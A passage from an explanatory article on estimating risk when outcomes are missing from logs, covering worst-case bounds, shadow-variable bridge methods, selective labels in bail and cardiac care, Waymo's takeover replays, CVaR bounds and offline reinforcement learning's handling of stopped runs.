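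A range this wide may not settle whether to carry on. If a safe finish gains 5 and a destruction loses 100, carrying on breaks even at a risk of about 4.8%, so we would need to know whether the true risk is above or below that.

| Unknown runs headed for destruction | Overall risk | Average gain from carrying on |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 540 | 1% | +4 |
| 12 of 540 (same rate as the recorded runs) | 2.2% | +2.7 |
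| 38 of 540 | 4.8% | 0 |
| 190 of 540 (the true number) | 20% | −16 |
| 540 of 540 | 55% | −53 |

The decision therefore depends on whether more than about 38 of the unknown runs would have ended in destruction. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* recommends handling data that are missing not at random either with what-if analyses like this one or by looking for more data on why the values are missing.

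Assumptions can narrow the range. If the unknown runs were at least as dangerous as the recorded ones, the lower bound rises from 1% to 2.2%. Assuming a limit on how much the odds of destruction differ between the two groups can also lower the upper bound.

Some engineers instead give every missing outcome a fixed penalty, such as −10 or −100. Wang and colleagues object that the size of the penalty can strongly affect how good a policy appears. In the running example, setting the penalty equal to the loss from a destruction amounts to using the upper bound of 55%, which is a defensible choice for a cautious team but not an estimate of the risk.

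The bounds also depend on knowing how many outcomes are missing. Without the dispatcher's list, an analyst would have only the log's 960 entries, and the same calculation would give 1% to 53%. That range covers only the logged runs. If N more runs are missing from the log, the upper bound for all runs is (510 + N)/(960 + N), which is 55% for 40 lost runs, 77% for 1,000, and approaches 100% as N grows. An analyst who cannot put an upper limit on N therefore has no useful upper bound for all runs.

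### Shadow variables

To get a single figure instead of a range, an analyst needs extra information about the missing outcomes. One source is a shadow variable, which is related to the outcome but does not affect whether the outcome is recorded. It has to meet two conditions:

- Among cases with the same outcome and the same X, the shadow variable does not help predict whether the log holds the outcome.
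- Among recorded cases with the same X, it does help predict the outcome.

Wang and colleagues describe a study of children's mental health in Connecticut in which many teachers' assessments were missing, perhaps because what teachers thought of a child affected whether they responded. Parents had also filled in reports. A parent's report is likely to agree with the teacher's view but, given that view, probably doesn't affect whether the teacher responds.

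An analyst can use the log to check the second condition, but generally not the first, because the first concerns outcomes missing from the log. They have to argue for the first condition from knowledge of the recording process.

### The next state as a shadow variable

In a log of a process with many steps, the state that follows an action can serve as the shadow variable. Wei, Qu and Miao (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs*, give the example of patients who skip a quality-of-life questionnaire because they feel worse. The hospital still records their later blood tests and vital signs, which carry information about the missing answers. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a model in which the current state and action determine the probabilities of what happens next.)

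Suppose 1,000 machines perform the same action in the same state, and 200 of them are damaged but keep working. Damage often disrupts the report of the outcome, so the log holds only 20 of the 200 damaged outcomes and 600 of the 800 undamaged ones. The log always holds each machine's next state, which is either slow or normal running.

| | Slow next | Normal next | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage recorded | 12 | 8 | 20 |
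| No damage recorded | 60 | 540 | 600 |
| Outcome missing | 128 | 252 | 380 |

The damage rate among recorded outcomes is 20 in 620, or 3.2%, and the true rate is 20%.

The method of Wei and colleagues begins by finding a bridge function, b, which assigns a number to each next state. The numbers must average out to the true outcome, which is 1 for damage and 0 for no damage. In the recorded cases, 60% of damaged machines and 10% of undamaged machines are slow next, so:

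0.6 × b(slow) + 0.4 × b(normal) = 1

0.1 × b(slow) + 0.9 × b(normal) = 0

The solution is b(slow) = 1.8 and b(normal) = −0.2. The analyst can find it from recorded cases alone because of the first shadow condition. If damaged machines are equally likely to be slow whether or not the log records their outcome, the 60% also applies to damaged machines whose outcomes are missing.

In the second step, the analyst keeps each recorded outcome and replaces each missing one with the bridge value of the next state. The replacements for the 380 missing outcomes add up to 128 × 1.8 − 252 × 0.2 = 180. Adding the 20 recorded cases of damage gives 200 damaged machines in 1,000, which is the true figure. The filled-in values are right only on average and mean nothing for a single machine, since no machine can have 1.8 or −0.2 units of damage.

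The third step carries the filled-in outcomes, or imputed rewards, through the Bellman recursion, a standard way to work out the value of a policy from the last step back to the first:

Q(state, action) = average of (imputed reward + V(next state))

V(state) = average of Q(state, action) over the actions the new policy would choose

After the last step, V is zero. Suppose the machines have one more step left, and the recursion has already given an average of 0.5 further damage events from the slow state and 0.1 from the normal state. Of the 1,000 machines, 200 are slow at the next step and 800 are normal. Q for this action is therefore 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.38 damage events. If the other action has a Q of 0.10 and the new policy picks each half the time, V is 0.24. These numbers count harm, so lower is better. Wei and colleagues also let the new policy depend on whether the previous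 outcome was missing, as a doctor might lower a dose when the last test result has not arrived.

When there are too many states for a table, the method fits the bridge using two competing functions. One gives the bridge values, and the other identifies kinds of recorded case in which the errors do not cancel out. The method chooses the bridge that leaves the second function the least error to identify.

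### How the method can go wrong

The method works only if different outcomes tend to lead to different next states. If damaged and undamaged machines were equally likely to be slow, the two equations would contradict each other. If damaged machines were slow 11% of the time and undamaged ones 10%, a solution would exist, but the bridge values would be 90 and −10, and small errors in the percentages would cause large errors in the estimate. There must also be at least as many possible next states as possible outcomes.

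When outcomes are rare, the bridge is imprecise even if every condition holds. The 60% in the first equation comes from only 20 machines, 12 of which were slow. If 9 had been slow, the estimated damage rate would have been about 28%, and if 15 had been slow, about 16%. Chance often produces differences of this size.

A small violation of the first shadow condition is harder to notice. Suppose slow machines are also more likely to have a broken transmitter, so that the 20 recorded damage cases split evenly between slow and normal machines. The method then gives a damage rate of 25% instead of 20%, and the error can't be detected from the log.

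### Weighting with a shadow variable

In the same paper on missing ratings, Wang and colleagues also deal with dropout, where everything after a certain step is missing, including the next state. They use inverse-probability weights, as for stopped runs, but let the probability that a step appears in the log depend on the outcome itself. The shadow variable makes it possible to estimate these probabilities.

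The table of 1,000 machines shows how, if slow or normal running is the shadow variable. Let u be the weight for a recorded damage case and v the weight for a recorded undamaged case. The weighted cases must add up to the known totals of 200 slow and 800 normal machines:

12u + 60v = 200

8u + 540v = 800

The solution is u = 10 and v = 1.33. These are the right weights, since the log holds one in ten damage outcomes and three in four of the others. The 20 recorded damage cases then count as 200.

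It is hard to find a shadow variable that is logged before the person drops out. For patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, Wang and colleagues use the previous score on a scale of consciousness. They argue that this score helps explain the patient's current health but, once current health is known, doesn't help predict whether the patient will leave intensive care. This assumption would fail if doctors considered the trend in the scores as well as the latest one. When the choice of shadow variable is doubtful, Wang and colleagues recommend checking how much the results change with a different one.

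### Results in simulations and intensive care

Wang and colleagues ran 250 simulated experiments in each setting. With 1,000 people followed for up to 10 steps, an estimate from the recorded steps alone was too low by 0.61 on average, and its 95% intervals contained the true value 82% of the time. With 500 people, the intervals contained it 90% of the time, so more data made them less reliable. The weighted estimates had almost no bias, and their intervals contained the true value 93–94% of the time. In these simulations the people who were doing well dropped out, whereas when catastrophes are missing, the worst outcomes go unrecorded.

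Both teams also used MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care patients, to estimate how well different sepsis treatment policies would work. Wang and colleagues found that about 72% of patients lacked a complete 48-hour record because they had left intensive care or died. They excluded the deaths, which they considered a very small share, and studied the early discharges. Weighting raised the estimated values by at most about 0.1, less than the standard errors of 0.3 to 0.6.

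The true values for those patients are unknown, so Wang and colleagues also took 4,490 complete records and deleted parts of them by a rule they chose. The doctors' existing policy had a value of 1.08 on the complete records. On the shortened records, the estimate was 0.50 without weights and 0.99 with them, though the interval around the weighted estimate was wide, from about 0 to 2.

Wei and colleagues tested their bridge method in simulations where low rewards were more likely to be missing, which is closer to the problem of missing catastrophes. It had the smallest error of the five methods compared, with 20%, 40% or 80% of rewards missing and between 64 and 2,048 runs of eight steps. Its advantage was greatest in long runs, because the other methods' errors built up from step to step. The advantage was smaller when the reward was a simple linear function of the state. The simulations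 suited the method, because Wei and colleagues calculated each reward largely from the next state and added a little noise.

In the sepsis data, the reward at each step was how far the patient's SOFA score, which measures organ failure, fell over the next four hours. The data included every reward, so Wei and colleagues hid some, mostly low ones. The table shows the estimated total improvement for one treatment policy.

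| Rewards hidden | All rewards known | Bridge | Weighting | Recorded rewards only | Ordinary imputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.94 | 2.99 | 4.15 | 4.54 | 6.22 |
| 40% | 2.81 | 3.39 | 5.58 | 5.81 | 9.55 |
| 60% | 2.46 | 3.81 | 7.10 | 7.33 | 13.17 |
| 80% | 2.32 | 4.98 | 11.91 | 11.76 | 20.02 |

The figures in the second column fall because this policy lowers the dose after a missing reward, so it treats patients differently when more rewards are hidden. Ordinary imputation predicts each missing reward from similar recorded cases, which assumes that rewards are missing at random.

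The bridge method was the most accurate in every row of the table. Wei and colleagues describe it as close to the correct value even when many rewards are missing, but with 80% of rewards hidden, its estimate was more than double the correct value. The standard error was only 0.03, so it did not reveal the overestimate. All four methods in the table overestimated the policy's value, which is the dangerous direction for a safety decision. A fifth method, which reweights runs by their actions, failed altogether, with values between about −7,100 and 10,700.

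The test was also easier than a real case would be. The recorded state includes the SOFA score, so an analyst could have recovered each hidden reward by subtracting one score from the next. And the team kept only patients with at least ten recorded four-hour steps, which excludes anyone who died or left in about the first 40 hours.

### When the missing outcome is a catastrophe

Wei and colleagues assume that the log has some chance of including each possible outcome in every situation. If it never included damage outcomes, the 20 recorded damage cases would be missing too. The analyst then wouldn't know how often damaged machines are slow, and couldn't write the first equation for the bridge.

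The next states narrow the range of possible damage rates. Of the 400 machines with missing outcomes, 140 (35%) are slow, compared with 10% of the machines recorded as undamaged. If a share p of damaged machines are slow, the share of the 400 that are damaged is (0.35 − 0.10)/(p − 0.10). Since p can be at most 100%, this share is at least 28%, and the overall damage rate is at least 11%. The overall rate is at most 40%, which would mean all 400 were damaged. Manski's method alone would give a range of 0% to 40%. If engineers damaged a few machines on purpose and found that 60% of them ran slowly, the estimate of the overall rate would be 20%, which is correct.

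This works only when a next state exists. Wei and colleagues assume that the log holds the state after every step, including the last, but a destroyed machine may send nothing. Adding a "record ended" state would not provide a valid shadow variable, because the end of the record is also why the outcome is missing. The added state would therefore predict whether the log holds the outcome, which the first condition forbids.

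Stopped runs cause a different problem, because a machine that the supervisor has stopped is intact in the next state whether or not it would otherwise have been destroyed. The next state therefore gives no information about the missing outcome, and the bridge has no solution. A reading from before the stop might work if the supervisor did not see it and if it is related to the warning signs the supervisor did see only through the outcome.

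Wang and colleagues' weights cannot make up for a catastrophe that is never logged, because there is no case to weight. The weights can also be too small when catastrophes are logged very rarely. In their simulations, Wang and colleagues set a minimum of 0.01 for the estimated probabilities to avoid extreme weights, which limits each weight to 100. If only one in every 1,000 destructions were logged, each logged one would need a weight of 1,000, ten times the limit.

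### Evidence from outside the log

A record that survives the catastrophe can sometimes supply the missing outcome. Insurance claims can show which machines their owners wrote off, searchers can find wreckage, and a death register can show what happened to patients after they left hospital. If such a source is complete and accurate, the analyst can use it to fill in the missing outcomes.

A second source that is incomplete or contains errors, such as insurance claims, may still serve as a shadow variable, like the parents' reports. The chance of a claim should then depend on whether the machine was destroyed but not on whether its recorder survived. An insurer that pays only when the owner can produce the machine's log would break this condition. So would a search that covers only areas with a good radio signal, since machines lost elsewhere would be missing from both sources. The analyst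 also needs to know how often a destruction leads to a claim, which can be estimated from the destructions in the log or from another fleet.

Outside records can settle the decision even though they don't show how the 500 stopped runs would have ended. Suppose searchers find the wrecks of all 40 lost machines. The known destructions rise from 10 to 50, and the bounds on the risk change from 1–55% to 5–55%. The range is almost as wide as before, but all of it is now above the break-even risk of 4.8%. Carrying on would therefore lose money on average even if all the stopped runs would have finished safely.

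## Outcomes hidden by earlier decisions

Searchers can find a wreck, but they can't observe how a stopped run would have ended. Many logs are missing outcomes like this because someone's decision determined which cases could continue. Computer scientists say such logs have selective labels.

The standard example is bail. A judge in the United States decides whether a defendant waits for trial in jail or at liberty, often with advice from software that predicts whether the defendant will miss court or commit a new crime. More than 60% of the US population lives in places that use such tools, according to Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*. The records available to train the software show reoffending only among people whom judges released. Khan, Tamer and Yao (2025), in *Inference on High Dimensional Selective Labeling Models*,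 write this kind of record as:

Y = 0 or 1 if D = 1; Y is not observed otherwise

D = 1 means that the judge granted bail, and Y is what the defendant then did. The censoring weights used for stopped runs would correct for the missing outcomes if the file recorded everything that influenced the judge. But a judge also sees how defendants behave in court and who has come to support them, and the file may not record either.

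### Learning the decision instead of the risk

Suppose a court handles 2,000 defendants, half with long criminal records and half with short ones. The judge is good at spotting which people with long records have changed.

| | Long record | Short record |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would reoffend if released | 400 (40%) | 200 (20%) |
| Released | 100 | 900 |
| Reoffended after release | 5 (5%) | 150 (17%) |
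| Reoffended or detained | 905 (91%) | 250 (25%) |

The judge released defendants with long records only when something outside the file was very reassuring, so just 5% of those released reoffended, against 17% of the other released defendants. A model trained on the released defendants therefore predicts a 5% risk for everyone with a long record. If the court relied on the model and released all 1,000 defendants with long records, 400 would reoffend instead of the predicted 50.

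The last row counts every detained person as a reoffender, which puts the groups in the right order. But most of those counted as reoffenders were detained, so the model would mainly predict whom the judge would detain.

*Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) reports a reversal in heart patients like the first one. Some heart disease leaves the electrocardiogram (ECG) looking normal, and doctors can confirm it only with an invasive test. They order that test for a patient with a normal ECG when something else alarms them, such as symptoms or a blood test result. Among tested patients, a normal ECG can therefore be associated with disease.

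Three models trained on tested patients' ECGs had an AUROC of 0.740 to 0.770 among such patients. (AUROC is the probability that a model scores a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who does not, so guessing gives 0.5.) Among untested patients, the same models scored only 0.381 to 0.478 at predicting major heart events in the next 30 days, worse than guessing. These events are an imperfect stand-in for missed disease, but models trained only on the types of heart attack that show on an ECG still scored 0.680 to 0.709, which suggests that the other types caused the below-chance scores. In a simulation, Schubert and colleagues got the same failure from a model given the tested patients' exact risks, so more records of tested patients would not prevent it.

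Retraining can entrench the error. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove this with an example that fits a lender whose applicants would all repay. Nine in ten applicants belong to group A and the rest to group B. The lender's model has one adjustable number, θ, which can't be negative. The model scores group A at −θ and group B at θ, and the lender approves anyone who scores at least zero. If θ starts above zero, the lender approves only group B and sees every loan repaid, and retraining raises θ to the highest value allowed. If the lender had trained the model on everyone's outcomes, it would have set θ to zero and approved all applicants.

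A test on the same records won't reveal any of these problems, because it leaves out the same people. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, points out that the evaluation data come from the decision system that the new tool is supposed to improve. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, warn that this could invalidate the accuracy assessments that the EU's AI Act requires for high-risk systems.

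### Forecasts that cause the deaths they predict

Many people resuscitated after a cardiac arrest remain in a coma. If doctors and family expect no recovery, they may withdraw life support. The patient then dies, and the death seems to confirm their prediction.

Suppose 100 patients show a sign that doctors think rules out recovery, although 20 of them would wake up with continued care. If doctors withdraw life support from all 100, their records will show that the sign predicted death every time.

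*Use of Prognostication Instruments in Prognostication Procedures of Postanoxic Coma Patients* reports that almost all deaths from brain injury among its hospital patients came after doctors withdrew care. Doctors also limited treatment early for about a third of the patients whose prognosis was indeterminate. In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) add that doctors develop their own judgement from these deaths, each of which looks like a correct prediction.

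*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,497 patients from one US medical centre. The outcome under continued treatment is known for 1,068 of them, of whom 726 recovered and 342 did not. It is unknown for the other 1,429. Doctors withdrew life support from 867 of these, and the other 562 had organ failure or another cardiac arrest. Elmer and colleagues treat the outcomes of those 562 as uncertain too, because doctors may have withheld aggressive treatment.

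Researchers have usually counted all such deaths as poor outcomes, which assumes that the doctors were never wrong. For an almost identical set of patients, Elmer and colleagues calculated a recovery rate of 26% under this assumption and 86% if everyone with an unknown outcome would have recovered. They consider a range this wide useless for prognosis. Leaving out the unknown cases would give about 65%, but this ignores the patients for whom doctors were most pessimistic. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025) compares several ways of filling in the unknown outcomes. According to Shen and colleagues, it showed that models can perform similarly on patients with known outcomes but make materially different predictions for the rest.

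### Asking experts what would have happened

Elmer and colleagues asked 38 international specialists to review the uncertain cases. The specialists met by video in groups of three or four, looked at each patient's history, brain scans and brain-wave recordings, and independently estimated the chance of recovery if life support had continued. They chose from seven categories, ranging from "no chance" to "more likely than not". The reviews took 1,032 hours of expert time.

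In 64% of the cases, at least one expert put the chance of recovery at 1% or more. All the experts did so in 16% of cases, and only some did in the other 48%. In 86% of cases, every expert put the chance below 10%.

The experts did well on one check. The researchers mixed in 30 patients who had recovered, without revealing the outcome, and no estimate for them was below the "25% to 50%" category. But these patients may have looked much healthier than the ones who died, so the check is weak evidence of how accurate the experts were on the hard cases. The experts also knew that the patients in the uncertain cases had died, and they had trained in hospitals where the same kind of forecast is self-fulfilling.

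Shen and colleagues used these judgements, three to five per case, to train and test prediction models. They evaluated patients with known outcomes separately from the others, rather than treating the judgements as true outcomes. For patients with known outcomes, they measured AUROC and the Brier score. For the others, they measured the average gap between the model's probability and the experts' average. In training, one setting controls how much weight matching the experts gets, and another gives extra weight to patients known not to have recovered.

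| Neural model | AUROC, known outcomes | Brier score, known outcomes | Average gap from experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 0.410 |
| Moderately aligned with experts | 0.883 | 0.230 | 0.122 |
| Strongly aligned with experts | 0.884 | 0.407 | 0.053 |

The three models look equally good by AUROC, but the first model's estimates of the uncertain patients' chances of recovery differ from the experts' by 41 percentage points on average, mostly because they are too high. The third model's estimates are close to the experts' but are badly wrong for patients whose outcomes are known. Its Brier score for those patients is 0.407, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get by giving each of them a 50% chance (lower is better).

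Part of this problem comes from the weighting. The strongly aligned model counts each known patient who did not recover 32 times, so recoveries make up only 6% of the weighted training data, although 68% of the known patients recovered. The models also had only a few early measurements, while the experts saw scans and brain-wave recordings. Richer data might let a model separate the two kinds of patient and reduce the trade-off. The strongly aligned model gives a low chance of recovery even to patients who all the experts thought had some chance.

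Sometimes another decision-maker has not intervened in similar cases, so their outcomes are on record. If a court assigns cases at random, a lenient judge's records show what happens when people whom a stricter judge would detain are released. Elmer and colleagues mention studies from places where law or custom rules out withdrawing life support, though doctors there may still treat patients less intensively when they expect them to die. Neither source helps if every decision-maker avoids the same risk.

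### Replaying the moment a driver took over

When a safety driver takes control of a self-driving car, the log records what the driver did next but not what the car would have done. Crash reports are a poor guide to these takeovers because they include only those that failed to prevent a crash. In the reports analysed in *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021), a collision immediately followed 68% of takeovers.

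Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, describe how the self-driving company Waymo simulates the missing outcomes:

1. The simulator starts from the car's recorded position, speed and sensor data just before the takeover. It runs the software version that the car was using at the time and works out where the car would have gone over the next few seconds.
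2. It checks whether that path overlaps with the recorded paths of other road users.
3. If so, a model of human behaviour replaces their recorded movements, since a driver might have braked or swerved if the car had stayed on its course.
4. If the two still touch, Waymo estimates the severity from the speed and angle of impact.

The study covers 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove around Phoenix with a safety driver in 2019, and 65,000 miles without one in 2019 and 2020. It includes 47 contacts, of which 18 happened on the road and 29 happened in simulations of what the car would have done if the driver had not taken over. More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no contact in simulation, although most takeovers were unrelated to safety. Schwall and colleagues expected none of the contacts to cause severe injuries.

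The simulated contacts differ from the actual ones in type and severity. Of the 16 rear-end collisions, 14 actually happened, usually because another driver hit the Waymo car from behind, which a safety driver can do little to prevent. Of the 15 collisions at an angle, such as those at junctions, 14 were simulated. Five of the eight contacts serious enough to set off an airbag were also simulated, including the most severe. A model trained only on the actual contacts would therefore learn almost nothing about collisions at junctions, since most of its examples would be rear-end collisions.

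These results depend on Waymo's assumptions about how other people would have reacted. Its model gives a single response to each situation, although real reaction times vary. At 30 miles per hour, a half-second delay adds nearly seven metres to the distance a car travels before braking, which can determine whether it crashes. In one case, a car was driving towards the Waymo vehicle in the wrong lane. Schwall and colleagues assumed that its driver was impaired or exhausted and would not have reacted, and the simulation produced a head-on collision. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) makes the simpler assumption that the other vehicle follows a predetermined path whatever the self-driving car does.

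Waymo's second step could also miss collisions. The replay ends if the paths do not overlap, but another driver may have avoided the car only by reacting to the safety driver's manoeuvre.

Engineers can check the simulation against driving without a safety driver. At the rate implied by the 46 contacts in supervised driving, the driverless cars would have had about 0.5 contacts in their 65,000 miles. They had one, which is consistent with the simulation, but 65,000 miles is far too few to confirm it. Replays suit car crashes because engineers understand the physics and need to simulate only a few seconds. If they didn't know the mechanism of a catastrophe, they would not know what to put in the simulator.

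### Bounds on the worst tail

If neither experts nor simulators can supply the hidden outcomes, an analyst can work out a range, as Manski did for average risk. Mansouri (2026), in *Hidden Tails*, does this for conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average loss in a chosen share of the worst cases. At a level of α = 95%, for instance, CVaR is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. The formula is:

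CVaR = the minimum over η of [η + average of max(loss − η, 0) / (1 − α)]

Here η is a cutoff that separates the tail from the rest. The loss in Mansouri's paper is a model's prediction error, on a scale from 0 to 1, not the harm an accident causes.

Two models can do equally well on the recorded runs, while the unrecorded outcomes determine which model is better. Suppose a log holds the outcomes of 250 out of 1,000 runs, and 125 of those 250 ended in destruction. One model always predicts a safe finish and the other always predicts destruction. A wrong prediction has a loss of 1, and we judge each model by its average loss over the worst half of the runs. On the recorded runs, each model is wrong half the time.

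| If the 750 hidden runs were | CVaR, always "safe" | CVaR, always "destruction" |
|---|---|---|
| All safe | 0.25 | 1 |
| All destroyed | 1 | 0.25 |

In the first row, the "safe" model is wrong 125 times, so errors make up a quarter of its worst 500 runs. The other model is wrong 875 times, so its worst 500 runs are all errors. The log is equally consistent with both rows.

This example places no limit on the hidden outcomes. Mansouri then adds a limit, set by a number Γ (gamma). Among cases that look the same in the log, the odds of the outcome in hidden cases must be between 1/Γ and Γ times the odds in recorded cases. If half of the recorded runs ended in destruction and Γ is 2, between a third and two thirds of similar hidden runs could have ended that way. If Γ is 1, similar hidden and recorded cases have the same risk.

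Suppose a model gives every run a 20% risk of destruction. The squared-error loss is 0.64 for a run that ends in destruction and 0.04 for one that does not. The log records the outcomes of half the runs, and a third of those runs ended in destruction. With Γ = 2, between 20% and 50% of the hidden runs ended in destruction, so the share among all runs is between 27% and 42%. The half of the runs with the highest loss includes every run that ended in destruction and some safe ones, and its average loss is between 0.36 and 0.54.

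Mansouri proves that such bounds are sharp, meaning that every value between them is consistent with both the log and the chosen Γ. The proof relies on the analyst knowing the model's prediction for each hidden case, and therefore its loss under either outcome. For the upper bound, the analyst gives the outcome with the larger loss the highest probability that Γ allows. The same choice is the worst case at every cutoff, which simplifies the calculation.

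In simulations, Mansouri increased the sample from 1,000 to 100,000 cases. The average width of the reported range, which includes sampling error, fell from 0.61 to 0.15, but the part due to hidden outcomes stayed at 0.09.

### Choosing which outcomes to recover

Some hidden outcomes appear in other records. For example, a hospital may not know what happened to patients treated elsewhere, but could find out by linking databases. If each search costs money, the analyst has to decide which cases to look up first.

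Mansouri's rule ranks each hidden case by how much ambiguity its outcome would remove per unit of cost. For a fixed model and cutoff, this is proportional to:

(range of probabilities that Γ allows) × (difference in excess loss between the two outcomes) / (cost of looking it up)

The excess loss is the part of the loss above the cutoff. Suppose the cutoff is 0.5 and the loss is again the squared error. A run with a predicted risk of 5% has a loss of 0.90 if it ended in destruction and almost none if it was safe, so its excess loss is either 0.40 or zero. A run with a predicted risk of 50% has a loss of 0.25 either way, which is below the cutoff, so we would learn nothing about the tail by looking up its outcome. The rule therefore favours runs where the model was confident and might have been badly wrong.

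To test this rule, Mansouri took 53,367 loans with known repayment outcomes and hid about 55% of the outcomes in 20 different ways, with defaults more likely to be hidden. Using the rule to recover about 16% of the hidden outcomes removed a median of 61% of the estimated ambiguity at a fixed cutoff. Recovering the same number at random removed 16%, and recovering those where the model was least certain removed none.

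The rule could guide a search for the 40 lost machines, but it cannot help with the 500 stopped runs or loans a bank refused.

A low CVaR also doesn't make a model useful. A model that predicts 50% for every loan always has a loss of 0.25, so its CVaR is unambiguously 0.25. The models that Mansouri trained on the loans had a CVaR of about 0.85 at the 95% level, but their average loss was about 0.14.

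### Where the odds limit comes from

The bounds are only as reliable as the value chosen for Γ, which cannot be estimated from the log. Mansouri accepts this limitation and treats each value as a declared scenario. Analysts who ignore the hidden cases also assume a value, Γ = 1, usually without saying so.

The loan data show that this choice can lead to wrong rankings. Mansouri hid the outcomes so that the true Γ was 3, then compared pairs of models by their CVaR. With Γ set to 3, the bounds ranked the models in 37 of 120 comparisons, all correctly. With Γ set to 1, they ranked the models in all 120 but got 16 wrong.

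Experts can help choose Γ. If 10% of recorded cases had the outcome and experts believe the figure for similar hidden cases is between 5% and 20%, Γ has to be at least 2.25. A better method is to recover a random sample of the hidden outcomes and measure the difference. For stopped runs, that would mean letting some of them continue, possibly to destruction.

The thousand runs show how much depends on the choice. Of the 460 recorded outcomes, 10 were destructions, and 540 outcomes are unknown.

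| Γ | Most destructions possible among the 540 | Highest overall risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 2.2% |
| 2 | 23 | 3.3% |
| 3.4 | 38 | 4.8% (break-even) |
| 5 | 54 | 6.4% |
| 24.4 | 190 | 20% (the true risk) |

An analyst who thought that doubling the odds was cautious enough would conclude that carrying on is profitable even in the worst case. The true value of Γ is above 24, because the supervisor was skilled and destruction usually wiped out the records. Few people would guess a number that high, but the decision depends only on whether Γ could exceed 3.4. Someone who had watched the supervisor at work might well be able to answer that. Stating Γ openly gives people with outside knowledge a specific figure to dispute, though it does not make the figure correct.

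The odds limit, like the copula-based estimate for stopped runs, fails if the recorded runs include no destructions. Any multiple of zero odds is zero, so the upper bound on the risk in the hidden runs is 0% no matter how large Γ is. To avoid this false certainty, the analyst must drop the odds limit and go back to the worst-case bounds.

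## Policies trained to stay close to the log

The methods described so far try to estimate risk, and several fail when the log contains no catastrophe. An engineer who only wants a safe policy may not need the estimate. If no recorded run got into danger, a policy that keeps to the recorded situations and actions should stay out of danger too, even though nobody knows how bad the alternatives are.

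### How an algorithm reads the end of a record

Most offline reinforcement learning methods estimate the value of each action using the Bellman recursion, usually with a discount that makes later rewards count for less. With a discount of 0.9, each reward counts for 90% as much as it would have one step earlier. A machine that earns 1 per step and never stops is therefore worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, or 10 in total.

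The algorithm calculates the value of a logged step by taking the recorded reward and adding 0.9 times its current estimate for the next state, a shortcut known as bootstrapping. At the last step of a record, it has to know whether there is anything to add. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, give this rule:

- If the environment ended the run, value = reward.
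- Otherwise, including at a time limit, value = reward + discount × estimated value of the next state.

The table applies both readings to the last logged step of a machine that earns 1 per step. In the third row, 30% of the stopped machines were headed for destruction, as in the thousand runs, but here they would have been destroyed on the next step. The figures count only lost earnings, not the cost of the machine.

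| Why the record ends | True value | Read as a real end | Read as a cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destruction | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Recording time ran out | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Supervisor stopped the run | 7.3 | 1 | 10 |

When a machine's transmitter goes silent, logging software may record the run as a timeout. If the machine was in fact destroyed, the step that destroyed it gets a value of 10, the same as a step by a machine that runs forever, and the policy learns to repeat it. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) notes that researchers often overlook the handling of time limits or leave it undocumented.

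The opposite mistake, treating a time limit as a real end, hides harm that comes after the recording stops. Pardo and colleagues describe a game in which jumping earns a reward of 1 but lands the player in a trap with a penalty of 1 on every later step. If the time limit counts as a real end, the best play is to jump on the last step, before any penalty arrives. If the game continues, the same jump is worth 1 − 9, or −8. The team also trained the hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, on runs of 300 steps. When its input included the time left, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end, and it would have fallen if the run had continued.

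Pardo and colleagues recommend bootstrapping whenever something other than the environment stops a run. This works well for ordinary time limits: a hopper trained this way on runs of 200 steps learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps. But a supervisor's emergency stop also comes from outside the environment, so the rule gives that stop a value of 10, as if none of the stopped machines had been in danger.

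*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) follows the same rule for ordinary endings, but for safety violations it multiplies the future value by a factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks as the violation gets worse. A factor of 0.7 would give the correct value for the stopped machines, since 1 + 0.9 × 0.7 × 10 = 7.3. However, the factor depends on a measured violation, and a run that a supervisor stopped in time may not contain one.

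### Pessimism

An offline algorithm can also misestimate the value of actions missing from the log. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an algorithm that overestimates an untried action soon tries it and lowers the estimate. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) points out that an offline algorithm can't try the action, so the estimate can stay arbitrarily high with no data to contradict it. A policy that picks the action with the highest estimated value will then tend to pick the actions that are most overestimated.

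The usual remedy is pessimism, which means assigning low values to actions that the log does not support. One simple method, pessimistic value iteration (PEVI), subtracts a penalty that depends on n, the number of times the action appears in the log:

Q(state, action) = average of (reward + V(next state)) − β/√n

β sets the degree of pessimism. Suppose braking earned 4 on average in 900 runs, and swerving earned 6 in four runs. With β = 6, braking is worth 4 − 6/30 = 3.8 and swerving is worth 6 − 6/2 = 3, so the policy brakes. An action with no records gets the lowest possible value. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* notes that the policy then avoids poorly recorded regions even if they are good. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) contrasts this with the optimism common in online learning, which encourages a policy to go beyond the data it has.

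### The lava grid

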